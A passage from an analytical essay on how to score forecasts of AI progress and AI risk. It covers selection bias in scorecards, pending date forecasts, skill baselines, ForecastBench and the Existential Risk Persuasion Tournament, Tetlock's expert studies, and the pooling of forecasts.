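| The 95 harmless ones | 0.007 | 0.810 | 0.000 |

Someone who asks only who foresaw the disaster is scoring just the five dangerous models, and will pick the doomsayer. The complacent rival looks best to a critic who collects only false alarms, because that critic counts just the 95 harmless models. The institute wins when all 100 models count, because its probabilities were closer to how often the forecasts came true. Grouped by stated probability, three in ten of its 30% forecasts came true, compared with only one in twenty of the doomsayer's 90% forecasts.

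After the 2008 financial crisis, economists who had predicted it got a lot of attention and credit for superior foresight. A fair test would also count the crises they predicted that never came. Tichy points out that crisis predictions go unnoticed in good years but bring forecasters television interviews and well-paid contracts in bad ones.

Giving disasters extra weight is a milder version of the same mistake. Suppose a scorer counts the penalty ten times whenever a model proves dangerous. An evaluator who believes the chance is 5% then gets the best expected score by reporting 34%:

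(10 × 0.05) / (10 × 0.05 + 0.95) = 0.34

The threshold-weighted score in the previous section avoids this because its weights depend on the level of harm in question and not on what happened.

Investigators have good reason to study disasters closely, since they may find that a laboratory ignored a warning or skipped a test. But they can't tell who forecasts better without also looking at what the same forecasters said about models that did no harm.

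### Date forecasts that are still open

Forecasts of dates lead to a similar error, because the events that have already happened are the ones that happened early. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 AI milestones a median waiting time of five years. Waiting times are exponential, which means that a milestone has the same chance of arriving in any month, however long it has been pending. The share that should arrive within two years is:

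1 − 2^(−2/5) = 0.24

After two years, about 24 milestones have happened, taking 0.95 years on average. All of them came before the five-year median, so a scorer who checks only those 24 will find that the forecaster was too slow every time, by about four years on average. The fair comparison is between the number of milestones the forecaster expected within two years and the number that happened, and both are about 24.

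Counting this way can reverse the conclusion. If only 12 milestones had happened, all 12 would still have come "early", even though the forecaster would have expected faster progress than occurred. If the milestones were independent, any total from about 16 to 33 would be consistent with the forecasts.

A scorer can use more of the information with a likelihood, which is the probability that a forecast gave to everything seen so far. A milestone that happened contributes the forecast's probability density at the time it happened. A pending milestone contributes the probability that it would take longer than two years. For exponential waiting times with rate λ:

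log-likelihood = d × ln λ − λ × T

Here d is the number of milestones that have happened and T is the total waiting time across all 100. The 24 that have happened took about 23 years in total, and the 76 pending ones add 152 years so far, so T is about 175 years. The rate that best fits the data is d/T, or 0.137 a year, which gives a median wait of 5.05 years. Leaving out the pending milestones would give a median of eight months.

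The same formula can compare forecasters. Suppose a rival had given every milestone a median of two years. These are the two forecasters' total log penalties, where lower is better:

| Milestones scored | Median of five years | Median of two years |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 24 that happened | 50.6 | 33.4 |
| All 100 | 71.7 | 86.0 |

The rival expected 50 milestones by now and was plainly wrong, but wins if the scorer leaves out the pending ones.

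The likelihood is reliable only if milestones are pending because they haven't happened. If a company stops publishing results on a test as soon as its models do badly, the milestones that drop out will tend to be the slow ones, and the rest will make progress look faster than it was.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Alexander graded the first two surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023). Both asked when AI would have an even chance of reaching each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. By Alexander's count, the 2016 respondents predicted six milestones too early and six too late, while the 2022 respondents predicted nine too late and none correctly or too early.

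The 2022 result looks very bad because all the medians in that survey were in 2024 or later. Any milestone reached by 2023 had to count as early, and none could yet count as late. A perfectly calibrated panel would also have had only early arrivals by then.

Alexander has better evidence that the panel's forecasts were too slow. The researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. If they had given all 32 milestones a 10% chance of arriving by then, they would have expected about three to arrive instead of nine. The nine weren't independent, though, since ChatGPT alone accounted for five of them. At least three others had happened before the survey began, so the researchers' mistake there was failing to keep up with the news rather than forecasting poorly. For example, a poker program had beaten top players in 2019, but the researchers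 put that milestone in 2027.

A scorer can group the 2016 survey's milestones by forecast date. In Alexander's table, eleven had medians of 2023 or earlier, so about half or more should have happened by then, and five had. That is good calibration, but the same researchers gave very different answers to similar questions. Their median date was 2061 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2138 for the automation of every occupation. A scorer who counted only one of these questions could make the researchers' timeline look decades shorter or longer.

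Later surveys moved some forecast dates earlier, but not all. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. They gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than the previous year's survey had found. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the 2022 panel expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals by 2037, while the 2023 panel thought it would take 22 years, or until about 2045.

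### Scorecards that disagree

Two other scorecards keep a running count of hits and misses. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions.

| Scorecard | Forecasts included | Who grades them | Result |
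|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | Panel and survey forecasts, company leaders' statements, Todd's own forecasts | Todd | Nearly everyone too slow |
| Taylor | A convenience sample of notable public predictions, preferably specific and near-term | Mostly Taylor | 9 of 12 predictions about 2025 overestimated AI |
| State of AI Report | Its authors' own yearly predictions since 2018 | The same authors | 33 hits, 13 partial hits, 23 misses |
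| AI Forecast Ledger | The most prominent public predictions | The Ledger, with blind checks by two language models | 1 hit among 5 settled, 6 still open |

Most predictions on the last three lists are that something will happen by a certain date. Such a prediction can prove correct or too fast, but almost never too slow, because an early event still counts as a hit. Events that nobody predicted don't appear. Only the occasional sceptical prediction can reveal an underestimate, such as Taylor's own prediction in 2023 that AI would still fail at a certain kind of word puzzle, or the State of AI Report's prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off.

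Deadlines add to the bias. Suppose 20 people predict when an event will happen, each naming a different year from one to 20 years away, and it happens after ten and a half years. Ten predictions were too early and ten too late. But after three years, only three deadlines have passed, and all three predictions were too early. Someone who counts forecasts as their deadlines pass will therefore overestimate forecasters' optimism at first, while someone who counts milestones as they happen will overestimate their pessimism.

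Choosing notable predictions can also skew the sample. Taylor acknowledges that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI soon. Of the 12 predictions about 2025 in her review, nine overestimated AI, one was partly correct, and two were sceptical. One of the sceptical predictions was the underestimate about word puzzles. The other was Gary Marcus's prediction that no system would manage more than four of a set of difficult tasks, which was the only fully correct prediction.

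The Ledger adds less evidence than it seems to. Two of its four misses are also among Taylor's nine overestimates: Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any single human, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that it would write 90% of code. With only five forecasts, one hit is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

The State of AI Report has a much longer record, but its 48% rate of full hits (57% with half credit for partial ones) depends on which topics its authors choose and how difficult they make the questions. They point out that predicting nothing unusual would score well without informing readers. In the editions from 2018 to 2024, they scored 67% on industry and research and 41% on hardware, geopolitics and investment, with half credit for partial hits.

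A count of hits and misses also doesn't show how large a miss was. In 2023, the State of AI Report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. The report graded this a miss, but it came true later. Todd looks at how late predictions came true and finds that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Readers who took "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. The Ledger gives such predictions the same mark as Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, making it pointless to train more of them.

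### How much selection could explain Todd's finding

Some of Todd's evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which he joined in August 2025. He forecast that the best score on the FrontierMath test would be 32% at the end of 2026. It was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He forecast a best score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most of the panel had expected even lower scores.

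Selection could explain why Todd found so many underestimates. If forecasts were unbiased and half came out too low, five underestimates in a row would happen only one time in 32, but a writer who could pick five examples out of ten would find five underestimates 62% of the time. Todd's own record is less one-sided than his headline, since three of his five formal forecasts fell within his intervals. If those were 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would miss two or more of the five about a quarter of the time.

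In October, Todd also graded forecasts for the end of 2026. A record test score can't fall, so by October a forecast of one could have proved too low but not too high. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of the year, and the companies passed that by July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for leading AI companies may prove too high, but nobody could know that until the year ended.

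These effects can't explain an error as large as the one on FrontierMath. The score passed Todd's forecast about a year before the target date, and nothing that happens by December can change that. The miss is 3.5 logits, three times the largest in the AI Digest survey for 2025. If the forecasts were well calibrated, searching many questions for a bad miss would find some surprises, but few this large.

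The AI Digest survey is a useful check because its organisers chose the questions in advance and published all the results. Its median forecast was too low on five of seven quantities and too high on two. An unbiased forecaster would underestimate at least five of the seven about 23% of the time. The underestimates on FrontierMath and RE-Bench were tiny, with a forecast of 1.1 against a result of 1.13 on RE-Bench. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also covers RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research. The survey's respondents expected much faster progress than most people did, so their results count against a claim that everyone underestimated progress but don't contradict Todd's claim about superforecasters and the public.

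Other evidence supports him on test scores. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that both groups also underestimated progress on three older tests. An analysis of a Metaculus tournament, published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters underestimated progress on tests generally. However, they overestimated the growth of computing power and research output and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

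The verdict can therefore depend on the choice of topic. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier set of predictions by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, and found that the technical predictions held up while the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Todd himself notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment or economic growth by now. His finding is convincing for test scores and mathematics, but it doesn't extend to everything people forecast about AI.

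### The famous problem that came 28 years early

Todd's most dramatic example comes from mathematics. The survey described in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* asked in 2024 when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd adds that by October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

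A defender of the survey could say that Todd chose this milestone because it had happened. If a milestone has a median of 30 years and a constant chance of happening each year, it has a 4% chance of happening within 21 months. Out of 30 such milestones, about one should happen by then on average, and there is a 70% chance that at least one does.

That defence is weak because researchers also expected AI to take decades to produce theorems worthy of leading journals, and AI has advanced faster than expected across all of mathematics, not just on one famous problem. They misjudged its progress in the whole field, although that is closer to one large mistake than to hundreds of separate ones.

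Other forecasters' scores depend on the date in the question. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027, which gets a log penalty of 2.66. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. That forecast gets a penalty of only 0.51. But if the yearly chance is constant, 60% by 2040 implies only about 11% by the end of 2027, so the expert and Todd may have held similar views.

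The resolution rule also affects the date recorded for an event. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), on which 17 people had a median forecast of December 2035, requires that the AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof. The recorded date is therefore the publication date. Todd notes that formal validation of OpenAI's result could take several years, so the recorded date could be long after the announcement.

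Taylor's list includes a forecast on the same subject by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. Taylor graded it false. OpenAI announced its solution about nine months after that deadline, while the researchers' median was off by about 28 years. But if a scorecard treated that median as the prediction "AI will solve a Millennium problem by 2054," it would count the researchers as right and McLau as wrong.

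### Grading forecasts before they are due

Ajeya Cotra's early review of her forecasts for 2026, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), handles selection better than most. In mid-January she chose two tasks in each of five areas, one she thought AI had about an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. A run of mathematical results in the summer prompted her to check her mathematics forecast, but she then graded all ten forecasts.

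| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Status on 13 August | Task with a 20% chance | Status on 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Very close | Make a film of festival standard, over ten minutes long | Not done |
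| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game or a very good visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

Cotra judged that, overall, AI was reaching milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The count of tasks supports that only weakly. If the chance of AI achieving a given task was the same every month, her probabilities implied that it would achieve 3.8 of the ten by mid-August. It had achieved three, or four with the ambiguous mathematics paper, which is almost exactly on schedule.

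A constant chance is probably the wrong assumption, because models improve during the year. If the monthly chance of success rises steadily from zero in January, Cotra's forecasts implied only about 2.6 completed tasks by August, and three or four is slightly ahead of that. Either way, ten tasks are too few to measure a 30–50% difference in speed. She also acknowledges picking the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to favour AI.

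*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, had the opposite result. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work by pace instead of by hits and misses. A pace of 1 means a quantity moved as fast as the scenario described, and 0.5 means half as fast. They estimated the overall pace at about 0.65 in February 2026 and about 0.75 in a July update.

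The result depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave a pace of 0.58 to 0.66, while averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't want that subject to dominate. Their reasoning is sensible, but someone who thinks computing power drives everything else could defend the higher figures.

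*AI 2027* scores much better when graded on pace than on deadlines. If events move at 0.65 times the predicted pace, one that the scenario placed eight months after publication would happen after about twelve. A grader who checked each event on its date could mark every one a miss, while Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts available. The scenario was even too cautious about revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

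Todd also points out that the scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. Grading its dates as medians therefore makes the authors look more overoptimistic than they were.

### Drawing up the list first

A scorer can prevent most of these problems by choosing forecasts by a rule that doesn't depend on outcomes. One good rule is to include every forecast that a named panel made before a certain day about a certain period. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows this, since 38 of its questions had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. If a panel made too many forecasts to check, taking a random sample is better than picking the most interesting ones.

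The rule should also set the grading date, so that nobody decides to grade because of a surprising week. Forecasts of dates stay on the list while they are pending, and the scorer compares the number of events expected so far with the number observed so far. For quantities that can only rise, the scorer should wait for the target date or state that only underestimates can be detected before then.

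Public statements are harder to collect fairly, because nobody keeps a list of the cautious predictions that attracted no attention. A scorer could at least choose the speakers first, then search everything they said during a fixed period. Each topic should get its own score, because a single average would mostly reflect how many questions the scorer included on test results and how many on politics.

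## Choosing whom to compare evaluators with

Scorers need a baseline forecast or another group to compare an evaluator with before they can tell whether the evaluator did well, even if their list of forecasts is complete and fairly chosen. Their conclusion can depend on which comparison they choose.

### Skill scores

A skill score turns the comparison into one number. For any penalty on which a perfect forecast scores zero, the formula is:

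Skill = 1 − S / S_ref

S is the evaluator's average penalty and S_ref is the baseline's. A perfect evaluator has a skill of 1, one who matches the baseline has 0, and one who does worse has a negative skill.

Suppose an institute forecasts 100 possible incidents, five of them happen, and its average Brier score is 0.06.

| Baseline | Baseline's Brier score | Institute's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0.250 | 0.76 |
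| A survey of the public | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| 0% every time | 0.050 | −0.20 |
| 5% every time | 0.0475 | −0.26 |

Both figures are correct, so the institute could advertise the 0.76 and a critic could quote the −0.26. Beating a constant 50% means little here, because nobody expected half of the incidents to happen. The 5% baseline is much harder to beat, but it is fair only if someone could have worked it out beforehand, for instance from earlier years. If the scorer calculated it from the outcomes, it relies on information that the institute lacked.

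### The same questions, information and date

Scorers can't fairly compare raw Brier scores from different sets of questions without first correcting for difficulty. The simplest correction is to subtract the average score on each question from each forecaster's score. A forecaster who scores 0.20 where others average 0.25 then beats one who scores 0.05 where others average 0.03. In *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues developed a more elaborate method of adjusting for difficulty when comparing forecasters.

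The information evaluators have can matter just as much. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a contest that compares AI systems with human forecasters. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and participants see each platform's current probability, or "price". Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how a forecaster would score by submitting that price unchanged. On the contest's index, where higher is better and a constant 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.93. Converting these results back to Brier scores gives the models that saw the price a skill of about 0.59 against a constant 50% and about −0.20 against copying.

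Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did convincingly better after a correction for the number of tests, though an AI system from the company Cassi AI and the median of the superforecasters came close.

Participants saw prices ten days older than the ones ForecastBench uses to measure difficulty. On 3,175 questions, the older prices had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer ones 0.0767, so a participant who copied the prices they saw exactly would have a skill of −0.10 purely because of the delay. The institute told Dominus that the newer price is the right reference because competing systems have their own tools.

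A longer delay affects the contest's best-known result. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the superforecasters had made their forecasts in July 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate to compare them with systems that answered later questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected to using the 2024 forecasts as the baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

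Contests in which people and machines answer the same questions at the same time avoid the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four quarterly contests on Metaculus, up to mid-2025. Professional forecasters did better than the machines in all four, though their lead in one could easily have been due to chance. AI has improved a lot since then, so those results don't establish who is better now.

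A published score can change even when the forecasts don't. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. The index depends on the average difficulty of all the questions in the pool, and that average had risen.

### One tournament and five headlines

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows that a single set of forecasts can support many different verdicts. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on nuclear, biological, climate and AI risks. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025.

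Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the combined groups debated and forecast again. Sharing what they knew could have made the two sides' final forecasts more alike, but the effect was probably small, since *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side materially moved the other's views.

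The questions used different units, such as dollars per kilogram of hydrogen and tonnes of carbon dioxide, so their errors cannot be averaged directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the gaps in standard deviations. A common way to calculate such figures is to subtract the typical participant's score on a question from each participant's score, then divide by the spread of all the scores. The institute equates a gap of 1.82 standard deviations with the distance between the 50th and 3rd percentiles, as in a normal distribution. By the same conversion, 0.18 standard deviations separates the 50th percentile from the 57th, and one standard deviation separates it from the 84th.

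| Result | Headline it could yield | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters and experts differed by at most 0.18 standard deviations | "Expertise adds nothing" | No clear difference on average over these 38 questions |
| The public trailed the median participant by 1.82 | "Forecasters trounce the public" | A large gap, though perhaps not all of it is skill |
| Individuals failed to beat "no change" or the current trend | "Forecasters are useless" | Individuals added little where little changed |
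| The median of many forecasts gained about 1 | "Trust the crowd" | Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between the two groups |
| Experts gave four AI outcomes 24.6% on average, superforecasters 9.7% | "Superforecasters missed AI" | Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by more |

The small gap in the top row wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the groups were equal. If the standard deviation describes the spread of participants' overall scores, and each group had about 85 people, the margin of error would be about 0.3, so a real difference of nearly half a standard deviation could still exist.

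The comparison with the public is also uneven. Members of the public filled in a survey, while the participants had months to read, argue and revise, with prizes for accuracy. Some of the 1.82 probably reflects that extra effort, but the gap is still large, which is a reason not to replace forecasters with an opinion poll.

The institute says the defeat by simple rules, which sounds the most damning, is partly due to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, and about quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who correctly gives disasters a small chance will often lose to a "no change" forecast over a short record, as with the 1% events discussed earlier, so that defeat is weak evidence against their view of disasters. Losing to the current trend on a slow-moving quantity is harder to excuse, because anyone could have looked up the trend.

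The median forecast was better than a typical individual's, but the institute found only weak evidence that it beat a forecast of no change, and no evidence that it beat extending the past trend. An organisation forecasting slow-moving quantities might do as well by extending the trend itself.

### What overall parity hides

Participants were too optimistic about climate technology and too cautious about AI. Experts made larger errors on the climate questions and superforecasters made larger errors on the AI questions, so the errors partly cancelled out in the overall comparison.

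| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, 2024 (per kg) | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured from the air, 2024 (million tonnes) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Chance given to the result on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | Happened |
| Chance given to the result on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | Happened |
| Chance given to the result on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | Happened |
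| Chance of Olympiad gold for AI by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened |

MATH tests mathematics, MMLU general knowledge, and QuALITY reading. The Olympiad is the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters expected less change than experts did on all six questions. This tendency would make their forecasts more accurate if a technology progressed more slowly than expected, but less accurate if it progressed rapidly.

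On the four AI questions, the average log penalty is 1.55 for experts and 2.60 for superforecasters. The product of the experts' probabilities is 65 times as high as the product of the superforecasters'. But the four outcomes shared a cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one or two independent tests than to four.

Four questions also have little effect on an average over 38. If experts had led by half a standard deviation on those four, superforecasters could have matched them overall by leading by only 0.06 standard deviations on the other 34. A government that chose its AI advisers from the overall result would conclude that it didn't matter whether it asked experts or superforecasters, even though the experts' forecasts of AI progress would have left it better prepared.

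Standardised scores can hide the larger failure, which both groups shared. If every participant had given the Olympiad result a probability of about 2%, all of them would have scored close to average on that question, and comparing them would not have revealed the error. Readers need the probabilities themselves to see that the experts also thought these results unlikely.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an earlier contest with a similar result, in which the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Experts and superforecasters both guessed too low. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters were still underestimating progress. Together with Todd's later scorecard, this makes it hard to attribute the tournament result to an unlucky choice of questions.

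### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The organisers also wanted to know whether short-run accuracy could help settle arguments about the distant future. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. If the most accurate short-run forecasters had mostly held one of these views, that would have been some reason to favour it.

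The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy on these 38 questions is therefore no reason to dismiss either the experts' fears or the superforecasters' calm.

The institute compared accuracy on one set of questions with opinions on another, and nobody can score the opinions yet. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the two views are equally plausible, or that forecasting skill is useless over long periods. A skilled forecaster might have better judgement about extinction even if equally skilled people disagree about it.

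A modest relationship could also have gone undetected. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and a few dozen questions measure skill imprecisely. Suppose only 30% of the variation in participants' scores reflected lasting skill. A true correlation of 0.25 would then appear as about 0.14 (0.25 × √0.3), which would probably not be statistically significant.

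Beliefs about tiny probabilities are hard to measure too. One reader of the announcement pointed out that the public's estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude when people gave odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, but nobody had tested that.

The experts may not have been typical of their fields either. Another reader noted that 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks unusually seriously. The gap between 6% and 1% may therefore partly reflect who signed up and stayed.

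A different indicator does favour the lower estimates. Participants who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower chances of catastrophe and extinction. Research on other forecasting contests has found that people who are better at this tend to forecast more accurately, but here predicting others' answers may also be easier for people whose own views are near the middle of the group.

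We should learn more from the questions due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters' log penalty will be 4.61 and the experts' 2.41. If he doesn't, the penalties will be 0.01 and 0.09, which are too close for us to learn much about either group.

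### Tetlock's experts and Caplan's easy questions

The dispute over who forecasts best goes back to Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock collected predictions from hundreds of political experts over almost 20 years. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* describes how the experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. On average they barely beat a random guesser, a result that became famous as the claim that pundits do no better than a chimp throwing darts. Tetlock also found a small group who forecast somewhat better than chance, according to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016).

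The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had left out the questions experts would find "dumb", which are the ones they agree on and are most likely to get right. In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* (Bet On It), Caplan added that the answer options made random guessing look too good. A random guesser choosing among three sensible ranges can't predict that the economy will grow by a million per cent, so the experts got no credit for knowing that it won't.

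An invented example shows how much this could matter. The guesser gives each of three outcomes a probability of one-third and gets a Brier score of 0.667, summed over the outcomes. Suppose an expert scores the same as the guesser on 100 hard questions. On 100 easy ones, the expert gives the right answer 95% and splits the rest evenly, for a score of 0.004. The expert's skill relative to the guesser is zero on the hard questions alone and about 0.50 on all 200, even though the expert's knowledge is the same in both cases.

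Caplan had identified a real gap in the evidence but hadn't shown how large the effect was. The economist Robin Hanson said at the time that it was a fine hypothesis and someone should test it.

Tetlock's side can fairly reply that people mostly pay for advice on questions whose answers aren't obvious, so a test on contested questions is closer to what experts are for. Easy questions would also help other baselines besides the experts. For example, a rule that projects recent growth would, like the experts, never predict growth of a million per cent. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, accepts Caplan's point about the chimp but argues that experts should be compared with simple extrapolation, against which they did badly.

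In Tetlock's study, Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts and worse than the chimp. Caplan acknowledges this, though he thought the book made too little of it. Tetlock also found that experts did about as well as "dilettantes". These were experts with doctorates forecasting outside their own field, but readers have misunderstood the finding because the word suggests well-read amateurs. The result suggests that specialising further adds little to a forecast, not that training is worthless.

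Tetlock took the critics seriously. In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), he and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that another group of critics had made reasonable and, more importantly, testable arguments. Tetlock also worked with Merkle and others on accounting for difficulty.

### Comparing crowds with crowds

Pooling means combining several people's forecasts into one, for instance by taking their average or median. Pooling one group's forecasts better than the other's can create part of the apparent difference between the groups.

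The gain from averaging follows from the arithmetic of squared errors. If x̄ is the average of the forecasts x and y is the outcome, then:

(x̄ − y)² = average of (x − y)² − average of (x − x̄)²

Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 20%, 40% and 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.64, 0.36 and 0.01, which average 0.337. Their average forecast of 50% scores 0.25, which is better by 0.087, the variance of the three forecasts. Pooling therefore helps most when people disagree, and doesn't help when they all make the same mistake. Medians don't follow this formula exactly, but they also cancel errors in opposite directions.

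*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap (2024)* gives Brier scores from geopolitical forecasting tournaments:

| | Average individual | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.166 | 0.146 |
| Other forecasters | 0.259 | 0.195 |

Superforecasters lead by 0.093 if we compare individuals and by 0.049 if we compare crowds. A scorer who compared the superforecaster crowd with the average ordinary individual would report a lead of 0.113, more than twice the lead between the crowds. Comparing the average individual superforecaster with the ordinary crowd would shrink the lead to 0.029.

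The paper also calls the ordinary forecasters' 0.259 worse than random guessing. That is true on the basic Brier scale, but on the doubled scale they would have easily beaten a constant forecast of 50%.

ForecastBench's use of pooled human forecasts has drawn two opposing objections. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* thought it unfair to compare a single AI model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. Good Judgment complained that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, without the team discussion and updating that normally improve their forecasts. Both objections are reasonable, and reporting results for individuals, simple crowds and teams separately would address them.

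The most famous claim about superforecasters is that they beat American intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts had classified information. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022) traces this claim to a study by Seth Goldstein and colleagues. The analysts traded on an internal prediction market, which scored 0.23 on a version of the Brier score. The Good Judgment Project, where Tetlock's team identified superforecasters, scored 0.15 with its best method, about 35% better.

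That method combined the latest forecasts from a selection of participants instead of using a market. It gave more weight to participants with good records, relevant expertise and suitable psychological test scores, then pushed the combined probability towards 0% or 100%. The researchers picked it after seeing the results, although several of their other methods were almost as accurate. When the project's forecasters also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. A simple average of their forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market.

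The study didn't isolate superforecasters either. A reader pointed out that the winning pool combined thousands of ordinary forecasters with a few dozen superforecasters. Good Judgment confirmed that no pool contained only superforecasters, and Leech and Yagudin corrected their review. The two still think the better pooling method explains part of the lead, but nobody has measured how much. Payment may have helped the project's forecasters, and analysts may have trusted secret information too much. Some analysts may also have been answering questions outside their specialism, such as an expert on the Horn of Africa predicting the price of the rouble.

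Tetlock's side deserves credit for how it pooled forecasts. A government that wants the most accurate probability should care that this method beat its own market, even if the forecasters were no better than its analysts. But this doesn't mean it should replace its analysts, since it might gain as much by pooling their forecasts in the same way.

Leech and Yagudin found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. It was an unpublished extension of work on disease forecasts, and the forecasters' advantage was about 3%. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment replied that most of the research in the review didn't include superforecasters, and that the best results come from combining them with experts. Leech and Yagudin gave a 40% chance that expertise brings significant gains on complex subjects such as machine learning. The tournament's four AI questions, which resolved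 later, are evidence for such gains.

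## When a warning changes the outcome

A warning about a dangerous model can change the outcome, because evaluators issue it so that somebody will act. The comparisons so far have assumed that a forecast can't affect the outcome, which is true of the weather. If a warning leads to safeguards that work, no harm follows and the warning looks like a false alarm, so the absence of harm doesn't show that the warning was wrong.

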